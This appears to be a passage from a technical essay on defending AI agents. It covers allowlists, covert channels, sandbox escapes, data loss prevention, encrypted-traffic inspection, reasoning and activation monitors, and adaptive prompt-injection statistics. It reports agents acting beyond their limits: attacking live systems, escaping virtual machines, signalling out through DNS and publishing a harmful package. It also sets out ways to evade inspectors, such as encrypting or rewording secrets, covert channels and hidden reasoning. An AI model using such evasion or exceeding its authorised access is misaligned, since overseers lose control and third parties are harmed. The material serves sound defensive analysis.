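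A list of permitted payees stops this attack, because the attacker's account isn't on the list, but it doesn't stop an instruction to pay a listed biller a second time. Even with a limit of one payment per task, a planted instruction to pay the wrong listed biller could use up the single payment. Something similar happens in another of Dongol's examples, where an agent may make a certain call only once and the planted instruction uses up that call before the plan reaches it. Dongol also considers revoking the payment tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. This guarantees relative integrity, but then the agent can't pay the bill.

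A monitor could enforce the right rule, such as one payment to this biller, but someone has to write such a rule for every task. CaMeL comes close, though only for tasks whose steps are known in advance.

Even relative integrity does not guarantee that the agent does what the user wants. If an invoice contains the instruction "change the payee to Mallory" and the agent obeys, the result passes Dongol's test, because the reference would make the same payment if the invoice had named Mallory as the payee. Rules based on the origin of data have a similar gap, since they usually treat whatever the user types as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues note that if someone tricks a user into pasting a stranger's text, the labels are wrong from the start.

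These omissions matter more as models improve. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

### Routes outside the boundary

Sometimes the boundary is missing. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had acted against real systems on the internet. According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner. Claude treated the systems it found as part of the exercise.

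In other cases, an agent finds a less obvious route. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mentions a case from September 2026, in which OpenAI paused training runs of an internal model after an agent contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Engineers can easily overlook such a service because it is meant for finding other computers, not carrying messages.

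Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer who runs someone else's program on private data needs to be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. Some leaks are easy to recognize, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read later. Others use a message that the program has to send anyway. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, which can encode data in its details. Covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information, are the hardest to find. A program can signal data by alternating between heavy and light work, which another program on the same machine can measure.

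The coding agent's choice of packages resembles Lampson's bill, because the boundary has to let the downloads through. A defender can calculate how much information that choice could carry.

If an agent can choose among N permitted requests that an observer can tell apart, each request carries at most log₂ N bits, and a series of k requests carries at most k × log₂ N bits. For example, an agent that may request any of 1,024 packages can send at most 10 bits per request, so it needs at least 26 requests to send a 256-bit key.

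| Permitted requests (N) | Most bits per request | Fewest requests for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 256 |
| 32 | 5 | 52 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 26 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 13 |

This bound helps a defender decide how many requests to permit. If the agent may make only five requests to a registry with 1,024 packages, it can leak about 50 bits. An attacker trying to steal a random 256-bit key would still have to guess the other 206 bits, which is hopeless. But the same limit does not protect short secrets. Two requests can carry a four-digit PIN, and one can reveal whether the company is about to be sold.

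The calculation covers only the choices that the defender has counted. If an observer can also distinguish 16 delays before each request, timing adds 4 bits per request, and 19 requests are enough for the key. If a request may contain text that the agent composes, such as a long search term, a single request can carry the whole key. If the developer instead supplies a fixed list of packages in a fixed order, the choice of package carries no information.

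Existing defenses for agents handle such channels poorly. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven systems that enforce rules outside the model. They rated all seven as covering harmful actions, but only three as fully covering confidentiality and none as closing every indirect channel.

### Faults in the mechanism

Even if the rules are right and cover every route, the software that enforces them may have faults. Anthropic's own allowlist proxy caused the company's most consequential incident, even though its review had concentrated on the newer parts it had built itself. The widely used isolation tools did not fail, and they had withstood well-funded attackers since long before AI agents existed.

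A widely used tool becomes more secure with age because people have had years to attack it, and each repair benefits everyone who uses it. Far fewer people have tried to break a proxy that one company wrote for its own product. Such a proxy also depends on that company's assumptions about what is safe. In the Cowork case, the code worked as its designers intended, but one of these assumptions was wrong. The case is therefore better evidence of untested assumptions in new designs than of programming errors.

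An agent may also be able to change the enforcement mechanism, which violates Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with it. GitHub Copilot's agent mode asked users to confirm commands but edited project files without asking, including a file with a setting that could turn confirmation off. In the attack Dongol analyzes, a planted instruction leads the agent to change this setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise have blocked. The code editor now asks the user before the agent edits such files.

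Mature tools can fail too, especially large ones. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which an engineer at the security firm told an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary virtual machine. The engineer counts three escapes, although the first only crashed the host computer. After the engineer updated the host, the agent got out through flaws that developers had already fixed, but not in the engineer's version of the operating system. The engineer then rebuilt the main virtual machine software from its newest source code. The agent searched for about 12 hours and escaped by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

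The agent did not escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine built for security with as few features as possible. It did crash the host again, and the engineer thinks it might have escaped with more time. The contrast supports Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep mechanisms small, since every extra feature of the ordinary virtual machine gave the agent another place to look for a flaw. The test doesn't show how often agents would try to escape unprompted, because escaping was the assigned task. The older operating system also made escaping easier, since newer versions had already fixed one of the four flaws used in the final escape.

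The 12-hour search matters because many protections work partly by making an attack tedious. A person gets tired or decides the target isn't worth more time. An agent can continue until it reaches its goal or someone stops it. In one of the incidents Anthropic found, Claude set out to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Claude couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways to get money for one without success. It then found another email provider. Fifteen real systems ran the package before automated scanners had it removed, about an hour after publication.

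Trail of Bits therefore recommends limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a fresh environment for each use. Together, these measures give the agent less time to find a flaw and prevent it from building on earlier attempts, though they don't repair the flaw itself.

### Whether better isolation would be enough

In 2026, agents at OpenAI broke through a package proxy, their only permitted route to the internet, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Security specialists have since disagreed about whether better isolation would prevent such incidents.

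Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, blames the sandboxes. He believes an openly available model from 2025, with suitable attack tools, could have escaped in the same way and attacked most networks. In his view, the incident surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

Alderson also finds the isolation poor. One rule blocked a single type of web request, on the mistaken assumption that this would stop agents from writing anything to the internet. Another approved the entire domain of a large cloud storage service. Alderson wants AI companies to run cybersecurity tests only on computers with no internet access. By contrast, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports a warning from researchers that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

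Alderson makes a good case for disconnecting the computers used in tests. The organizers can often supply everything the agent needs in advance, and disconnection blocks harmful uses of approved sites as well as unapproved routes. Most deployed agents can't work offline, though. The coding agent needs its registry, and Cowork needs Anthropic's servers. A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented the Cowork theft or a second payment to a listed biller, since neither involves escaping one.

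Few people who put isolation first would rely on it alone. Willison agrees with the security researcher Johann Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker, but Rehberger also recommends monitoring the agent. Alderson thinks the sandbox design was only part of the problem at OpenAI, because a monitoring tool raised an alarm before the Hugging Face breach and staff let the run continue.

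Another problem, according to Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is that agents can influence one another. Agents in separate sandboxes found they could leave instructions for each other in a shared package store, and these instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that if the agents were personal assistants connected by email and shared documents, they would have the ingredients of a worm, an attack that copies itself from one machine to the next. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on planted instructions that copy themselves, although Green knew of no such attack outside of tests. Such a worm would not have to break any sandbox, because it would travel in messages the agents are allowed to read and send. Cutting the agents off from each other would stop it, but would also take away the email and shared documents they need for their work.

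## How content inspection works

In the Cowork theft and the double payment, the agent did only what the rules permitted, and the harm depended on which files it sent and which bill it paid. Catching such cases requires judging the content of the agent's actions. Companies inspected content before AI agents existed, mainly to keep employees from leaking customer records and trade secrets, and many of their methods also apply to agents.

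This older practice, data loss prevention (DLP), covers data in three states. Data at rest is in storage, where a scanner might find a copy of the server key in a shared folder. Data in use is being handled by a person or program, and software on the device can watch for copying, printing or screenshots. Data in motion is crossing a network, where a filter can inspect outgoing mail and uploads. A scan of stored data leaves time to move the key somewhere safer, but a network filter must block the key before it leaves the network.

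### Recognizing sensitive data

The simplest filters search for a pattern. Microsoft's *Credit card number*, a reference page for the company's DLP software, describes a filter that looks for 14 to 19 digits in the format of a card brand. Order numbers and other harmless numbers can look the same, so the filter also applies the Luhn test, which the card industry uses to detect typing errors:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
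2. If the result has two digits, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10.

For 4000 1234 5678 9017, the doubled digits contribute 33 and the others 27, so the total is 60 and the number passes. If the last digit were 8, the total would be 61 and the number would fail. The test removes about 90% of chance matches. The filter reports high confidence if it also finds an expiration date or a term such as "security code" within 300 characters, and low confidence if it finds only a valid number.

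A pattern can catch a card number that the company has never seen, but an agent can get past it by spelling out the digits or splitting the number between two messages. Keys are harder to find this way, because many have no checksum or fixed format. A filter can look for long random-looking strings, but programmers use many harmless ones, such as the identifiers of code versions.

Exact matching avoids most of these false alarms by searching for a company's actual records. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes how it works:

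1. The company makes a table of records, such as customers' names and US social security numbers. It can hold up to 100 million rows.
2. Software converts each value into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input but is impractical to reverse. It mixes in a salt, which is extra random data, so that nobody can look up the hashes in a list prepared in advance. The company uploads only the hashes.
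3. When the filter finds a number that looks like a social security number, it hashes the number and searches the table for the result.
4. If it finds a match, it looks nearby for other values from the same row, such as the person's last name, which raise its confidence.

Suppose the table lists Isaiah Langer with the number 987-65-4320. An email with that number and the name "Langer" produces a confident match, while a nine-digit part number probably produces none. The company can have the filter ignore hyphens and capitals, but an agent could get past it by reversing the digits, since the reversed number has a different hash. The same method could protect the coding agent's key. A filter could hash every string of the right length in an outgoing email and compare the results with the key's hash. It would detect a plain copy, but not one the agent had encoded.

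Documents need a method that tolerates edits, because one changed comma gives the whole text a different hash. Document fingerprints solve this by hashing many short passages. One way to choose which hashes to keep is an algorithm called winnowing. Take the sentence "The merger with Northwind closes on the first of May":

1. Divide the text into overlapping sequences of three words: "the merger with", "merger with Northwind", and so on. This sentence has eight.
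2. Hash each sequence. Suppose the hashes are 77, 42, 18, 63, 90, 35, 51 and 24.
3. Slide a window across four hashes at a time and keep the smallest in each window. The first three windows all give 18, the fourth gives 35 and the fifth gives 24.
4. Store 18, 35 and 24 as the fingerprint, and compute fingerprints for outgoing documents in the same way. Any hash in common suggests copied text.

If each sequence has k words and each window has w hashes, two texts that share at least w + k − 1 consecutive words always have a fingerprint in common. Here that means six words, which contain four complete sequences and so fill a window. An agent can defeat the method by changing every third word, which leaves no sequence intact, or by translating or paraphrasing the text.

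Companies also use fingerprints to recognize forms. In an example from Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting*, a company uploads its blank patent form, and the software detects completed copies because they contain the same standard text. It can't detect them in password-protected files or in files that contain only images. Employees might find it tedious to add passwords or convert files to images, but a coding agent can do either with a short script.

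The last method, a trained classifier, doesn't need a known text to compare with. The company collects examples of confidential documents, such as merger documents, and of ordinary business documents. A program learns which features distinguish them, then scores each new document. The classifier can recognize a new merger memo that shares no sentences with earlier ones. But it may flag a news article about a merger, and it may miss a memo in an unusual style, for example if an agent rewrites it as a story about two families combining their households.

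### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

An inspector can err in two ways, and each has its own rate:

miss rate = harmful cases let through ÷ all harmful cases

false alarm rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Most inspectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as harmful. Suppose a company tests a classifier on 100 emails that contain secrets and 1,000 that don't:

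| Threshold | Secrets missed | Miss rate | Harmless emails flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 4% | 120 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 15% | 30 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 45% | 2 | 0.2% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Only a better classifier, or more information about each case, can reduce both. A buyer therefore learns little from a miss rate without the false alarm rate, because a filter that flags every email never misses a secret.

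Microsoft's fingerprint settings work the same way. An administrator chooses what share of a document must match the form, between 30% and 90%. A higher share gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The strictest setting requires identical text, so it misses a document with even a small change.

One filter can also have two thresholds that trigger different actions. Practical 365's *New Interface and New Capabilities Make It Easier to Manage Sensitive Information* describes a rule that blocks an email at high confidence but only warns the sender at lower confidence. The warning helps careless employees, who may not have noticed a card number in an attachment. It is less useful for an agent that is already following a planted instruction to send the number.

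Both rates depend on the test cases. A filter can have excellent rates in a test and still be inadequate in use if harmful cases are so rare that most alarms are false, or if an attacker has adapted to it.

### Opening encrypted traffic

Most internet traffic is encrypted between the program that sends it and the server that receives it. A proxy between them can usually see the destination and the amount of data, which is enough to enforce an allowlist, but it can't search the contents for a key. To inspect them, a company has to open the encryption on the way:

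1. It installs a certificate on the agent's computer that tells programs to trust the company's proxy when it vouches for any website.
2. When the agent connects to the package registry, the proxy answers in the registry's place and presents a certificate that it has just made in the registry's name.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and inspects it. If it finds nothing wrong, it sends the request to the real registry over a second encrypted connection.

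Attackers use the same technique, called a man-in-the-middle attack, to spy on traffic. Here the computer's owner has agreed to it, but it still creates risks. All the traffic, including passwords, is readable in one place. Anyone who steals the proxy's signing key can impersonate any website to every computer that trusts the proxy. The agent's computer also relies on the proxy to check the registry's identity, so a fake registry may go unnoticed if the proxy checks carelessly. Some programs accept only certain certificates and refuse to work through such a proxy, so administrators often exempt their traffic from inspection.

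A company can reduce the risk by intercepting less traffic. The proxy that Anthropic added to Cowork after the theft intercepts only traffic to Anthropic's own servers. It checks the session token and blocks header fields that could make those servers fetch material from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because that is the only place where requests can be identified as belonging to its session. To the servers, they look like requests from any other customer. However, the proxy then shares a machine with the code that the agent runs, and an agent that gained full control of the machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

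Inspection can also happen before encryption. A mail tool, for example, can pass each message to a filter before sending it, without any interception. The filter checks only data that goes through the tool, so a script can avoid it by opening its own connection. Neither approach helps if the agent encrypts the key before sending it, because the proxy removes the outer layer of encryption and finds unreadable data inside. The proxy could refuse everything it can't read, but it would also refuse many legitimate files.

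### Where to inspect an agent

DLP concentrates on the data and where it is going. Inspectors of agents can also read what led to an action, sometimes including the model's own reasoning. For the coding agent, the possibilities are:

| What the inspector reads | A harmful case | Earliest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text and tool results | Package documentation with a hidden instruction to email the key | Before the agent reads the text |
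| Proposed actions | A command that opens the key file | After the agent proposes the command, before it runs |
| Outgoing data | An email that contains the key | Just before the email leaves |
| Written reasoning | A plan to look for another credential after a login error | Often before the agent proposes an action |
| Internal activity | A pattern of activity like that in known cases of deception | While the model is still producing its text |

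In Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can inspect the results before they enter the prompt. A small, fast model can do the inspection. Anthropic recommends scanning the results of any tool that uses the network as strictly as web pages, even if the tool is trustworthy. For example, a connector to the code-sharing site GitHub can pass every malware check and still deliver a project description with planted instructions.

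The company accepts the delay because evidence gathered later may be useless. Once a planted instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. Scanning when a session starts is also becoming more important as agents keep more memory between sessions, because the agent reloads any instruction that gets into its memory every time it starts.

A scanner has to judge incoming text before anyone knows what the agent will do with it. For example, an article about prompt injection may quote a malicious instruction that the agent would ignore. Blocking the article would be a false alarm, even though the scanner correctly recognized the instruction.

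An inspector of proposed actions has more information, because it can compare each action with the user's request. Opening the key file is suspicious when the task is to fix a test, but not when the user has asked the agent to replace the key. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. Overeager actions go beyond what the user authorized, and many are less obvious than the dangerous commands in the study of testers.

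A command can also reveal little about its effects. If the agent writes a script in one step and runs it in the next, the second call may contain only the script's name. An inspector that looks at one call at a time would also have to read the script, and perhaps the files it uses.

Inspecting outgoing data avoids this problem, because it doesn't matter which script produced an email if the filter can recognize the key in it. All the DLP methods apply here, and they have the same weaknesses. An agent may disguise data unintentionally, for instance by compressing a folder. And if an agent leaks the key through its choice of packages, no single request contains anything a filter could recognize.

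### Blocking, escalating and logging

An inspector's verdict prevents harm only if something acts on it in time. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a detection can trigger an automatic safeguard, prompt a review by a person, or be recorded for later.

Blocking is the fastest of the three responses and the only one that can prevent harm without a person stepping in. But every false alarm interrupts the agent. If auto mode's classifier wrongly blocks a command, the agent has to find another way to do legitimate work. Companies therefore tend to block only when the inspector is confident or the possible harm is severe.

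Escalation sends uncertain cases to a person. If the action waits for an answer, a correct answer can still prevent the harm, but the agent is idle while it waits. If the action goes ahead, the person may only be able to limit the damage. People also get used to approving requests, as the study of testers showed. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, although most of the requests may have been harmless. Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble.

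Logging disrupts work the least, because a false alarm takes up an investigator's time but doesn't stop the agent. It suits reversible actions. If the coding agent deletes a test, the developer can restore it from the project's history. If the agent emails the key, nobody can retrieve the email, but the company can replace the key if it notices the leak before the recipient uses it. The amount of harm therefore depends partly on how soon someone reads the log. In March 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI's monitor reviewed sessions after they had ended.

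Logs can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for when the agent acted. After a security exercise, Anthropic employees posted a working malicious prompt on Slack to discuss it, and one of them pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a canary string, a unique piece of text that would show an agent had picked up the prompt if it appeared elsewhere. Exact matching works well here because the defenders chose the text and nobody had a reason to disguise it.

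### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The coding agent might write that the login has failed and that it will look for another password in the configuration files. A monitor that reads this reasoning as it appears can intervene earlier than one that waits for the command to open the files. Reasoning can also reveal why an agent acts. For example, an edit to a test could be a repair or an attempt to hide a fault, and the edit alone may not show which.

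*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor. The monitor may read the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Auto mode's classifier never sees the agent's explanations. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning gains evidence about its intentions, but the agent produced that text and an attacker may have influenced it.

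*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods. It warns that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and that developers' choices could make the reasoning less informative. Models don't need to write down everything that affects their behavior, and a monitor can't flag a plan that never appears in the text.

By December 2026 there was evidence of such a decline. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor and colleagues tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected. Written reasoning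 is still useful, since an explicit plan to steal a key is good evidence, but a monitor's miss rate measured on one model may underestimate its miss rate on the next.

### Reading internal activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next piece of text from them. Monitors can read these numbers directly. The simplest tool is an activation probe, a small classifier that developers train in three steps:

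1. They run the model on examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless, and record the activations a₁, a₂, …, aₙ at a chosen point in the model.
2. They fit a set of weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ and a constant b, so that the score w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b tends to be high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones.
3. In use, the probe computes this score as the model works and raises an alarm when it exceeds the threshold.

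This is the basic linear form, and some probes are more complicated. A probe adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. It can also produce a score before the model finishes writing a tool call. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, a forum post, argues that the relevant information is already in the activations before any text appears. That may often be true, but the probe still has to detect that information. A probe trained on one kind of deception may miss another, and the score alone doesn't show why the probe raised an alarm.

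Developers therefore often use a probe as the first stage of a cascade, in which a test that needs little compute dismisses most harmless cases and a more compute-intensive one examines the rest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the idea, which became known through earlier work on recognizing objects in images. If a language-model classifier uses 100 times as much compute as a probe and the probe passes on 2% of cases, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 times the probe's compute per case, instead of 100 times. In 2025 work that the paper cites, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that such a system kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

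If the probe doesn't flag a harmful case, the better classifier in the second stage never checks it, so the cascade misses at least as many harmful cases as the probe does. The probe therefore needs a low threshold, which produces more false alarms for the second stage to remove. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade, from probes through AI reviewers and investigators to people.

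Probes may also catch some cases that text filters miss. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites a finding by Youstra and colleagues that probes were better than language models at detecting attacks written in cipher. This is likely because a model has to decode the cipher to follow the instruction, so the meaning can appear in its activations even when a monitor can't read the message. The finding doesn't show that a probe would catch an encoded secret in an outgoing file.

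A newer approach translates activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

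The researchers used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model had an unstated belief that it was being tested, which a monitor of its written reasoning would have missed. In a separate test, AI investigators tried to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the method did better than those without it. But training rewards the reconstruction rather than the truth of the description, so a readable description can still be wrong, and the researchers therefore checked their findings about Claude with other methods. Generating a description also requires running a model as large as the original, which takes far more computation than a probe.

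Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, had long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, the team has moved over the previous year toward work that is likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behavior that doesn't show in the model's text. One reason is that Anthropic already needs such tools to catch misbehavior and to investigate incidents, where the cause often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is the concern that monitors of written text will catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations, which implies that they still need development and testing.

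These monitors also need access to the running model. A company that uses a closed model over the internet can inspect its own agent's incoming text, actions and outgoing data, but it usually can't read the activations and has to rely on the model's developer to do so.

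## Why inspection alone is not enough

With a good enough inspector, an agent would hardly need boundaries. The coding agent could have access to the whole laptop and the whole internet, because the inspector would stop only its harmful actions. This has become more plausible as models have become better at resisting attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for browser agents.

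Inspection can fail at several points. The material the inspector reads must contain something that distinguishes the harmful action from harmless ones. The inspector must interpret this material correctly, even if an attacker wrote some of it to mislead. The inspector must also reach a verdict before the harm occurs, and a program or a person must then act on it.

### Secrets that look like random data

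If an agent encrypts a secret before sending it, a filter that reads only outgoing data can't recognize the secret. Suppose the secret is the PIN 4071, and the agent and the attacker share four random digits, 3852. The agent adds the two numbers digit by digit, drops any tens and sends 7823. The filter can't recover the PIN from 7823, because every possible PIN could have produced it. If the PIN were 0000, the random digits would have been 7823, and if it were 9999, they would have been 8934. All sets of random digits are equally likely, so even a perfect filter would get no information about the PIN.

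This method needs one random digit for each digit of the secret. Ordinary encryption uses a short key for messages of any length, and its designers aim for output that nobody without the key can distinguish from random data in a practical amount of time. The agent and the attacker don't have to agree on a key beforehand, because a planted instruction can include the attacker's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message but not to decrypt it.

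Even if a company blocked all random-looking data, the agent could write the encrypted secret as ordinary words in an email. Each word in a list of 256 can stand for eight bits, so a 256-bit key takes only 32 words. A careful reader might find the email odd but couldn't show that it contained a key.

An inspector that also reads the agent's commands has a better chance, because it may see the agent open the key file and encrypt the contents. But if the agent does this with a script, the inspector has to work out what the script will do before it runs.

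### Why no detector can be perfect

In 1984 Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, proved that no program can distinguish viruses from harmless programs without ever making a mistake. A similar argument applies to scripts that leak a key:

1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. It examines any script and always determines correctly whether running the script would leak the key.
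2. The agent writes a script that contains a copy of the detector and applies it to the script's own text.
3. If the detector's answer is "harmful", the script stops without doing anything. If the answer is "harmless", the script leaks the key.
4. Either answer is wrong, so the detector isn't perfect.

The proof rules out only a detector that makes neither kind of error. An inspector could avoid all misses by blocking every script it can't fully analyze, though it would also block much ordinary code. The proof also applies only to predicting what a script will do, which a sandbox doesn't need to do if it stops the script when it tries to open a connection. The proof doesn't show how often a real inspector would be wrong about the scripts agents write in practice.

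A script's behavior can depend on something the inspector hasn't seen. For example, a script may download a file and run the commands in it. When the inspector reads the script, the attacker may not have written that file yet.

### A request that seemed to be the user's own

Sometimes an inspector can read everything and still have no reason to object. Anthropic describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The email looked like ordinary collaboration, and the prompt read like routine instructions. But one of its setup steps told Claude Code to read the file containing the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted the prompt. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

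Anthropic's model training and classifiers rely heavily on what the user wants, and in this case the user had typed the request. The company says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. Developers sometimes have good reasons to send credentials to another machine. This request was harmful because of who owned the address and because the employee didn't know who owned it, and neither fact appeared in the prompt.

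Since all 25 runs used the same prompt, the result doesn't show how often such phishing would succeed in general. A stricter inspector might also have done better by refusing to send credentials to any unfamiliar address, whoever asks, much as auto mode's hard denies are supposed to work. But it would have to detect that the encoded text contained credentials, and it would also block developers with a legitimate reason to send them. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or by denying Claude access to the credentials file.

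### Attackers who study the defense

When the content does contain evidence of an attack, the inspector still has to interpret it correctly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 published defenses do this against attackers who adapt. The defenses were designed to protect against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. For most of the defenses, the creators had reported attack success rates near zero.

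For each defense, the researchers picked the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to produce the next candidates. In one version, a language model rewrote the candidates. In another, the attacking model itself learned from the scores. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defenses by hand.

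| Type of defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defenses) | Extra text in the prompt directs the model toward the user's task or away from harmful output | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (3) | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% for one, 100% for the other two |
| Detectors (4) | A separate classifier scans what the model reads or writes | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
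| Hidden checks (2) | A test unknown to the attacker reveals whether a text changes the model's behavior | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The defenses had done much better in earlier tests, where two of the prompting defenses let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks and one of the training defenses let through 2%. Human attackers were even more effective than the automated search. On a subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded in every scenario.

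Of the defenses, the four detectors are the closest to inspection alone. Many of the texts that got past them contained no obvious attempt to override the user's instructions. A detector strict enough to flag these texts would also flag many ordinary messages, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defenses. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

These attackers had advantages that real attackers may lack. They had plenty of computing power, and they saw the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. At least three of the four detectors were small classifiers, much weaker than the language models that companies now use as judges. A 90% success rate means that an attacker who could keep trying usually found a text that worked, not that 90% of malicious messages got through.

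But other tests have found the same weakness. Narisetty and colleagues cite work by Jia and colleagues on a detector called Attention Tracker, which scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another test. An adaptive attack that added only separator characters raised the miss rate to 100%. The few adaptive tests of fixed rules have found no comparable failure, though they used weaker attacks.

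### What repeated attempts add up to

Newer models resist injection much better. Anthropic reports that attacks from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Gray Swan took the attacks from a contest among thousands of experts and selected those that worked on several models. The benchmark measures whether the model obeys an attacker rather than whether a separate inspector notices the attack, but both depend on recognizing malicious text.

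A low rate for one attempt can still become a high rate for many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. The formula predicts 1 − 0.953^10, or 38%, after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. Narisetty and colleagues attribute Gray Swan's three figures to a coding test. Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports tests done before release, gives much lower rates for that test, 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200, with the model reasoning before it answered.

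VentureBeat reports that, without extra safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 (released by Anthropic in February 2026) resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
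|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | About 0.1% | 100 | About 10% | 5–6% |

The measured rates are lower than the predictions, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose the attacks on Opus 4.5 never work in 37% of the scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the remaining 63%. The average for a single attempt is then 4.7%. After 10 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in 34% of all scenarios, and after 100 in 63%, almost exactly as measured. The real differences are probably more gradual, but the average can mislead because in the vulnerable scenarios of this example, an attacker has an even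 chance of success after nine attempts. A company usually can't know in advance whether its agent is in such a scenario.

The result for Opus 4.7 is too imprecise for this comparison. Any rate between 0.05% and 0.15% rounds to 0.1%, so the formula could predict between 5% and 14% after 100 attempts, a range that includes the measured 5–6%. An adaptive attacker also learns from failures, which could make later attempts more successful and partly offset the effect of hard scenarios.

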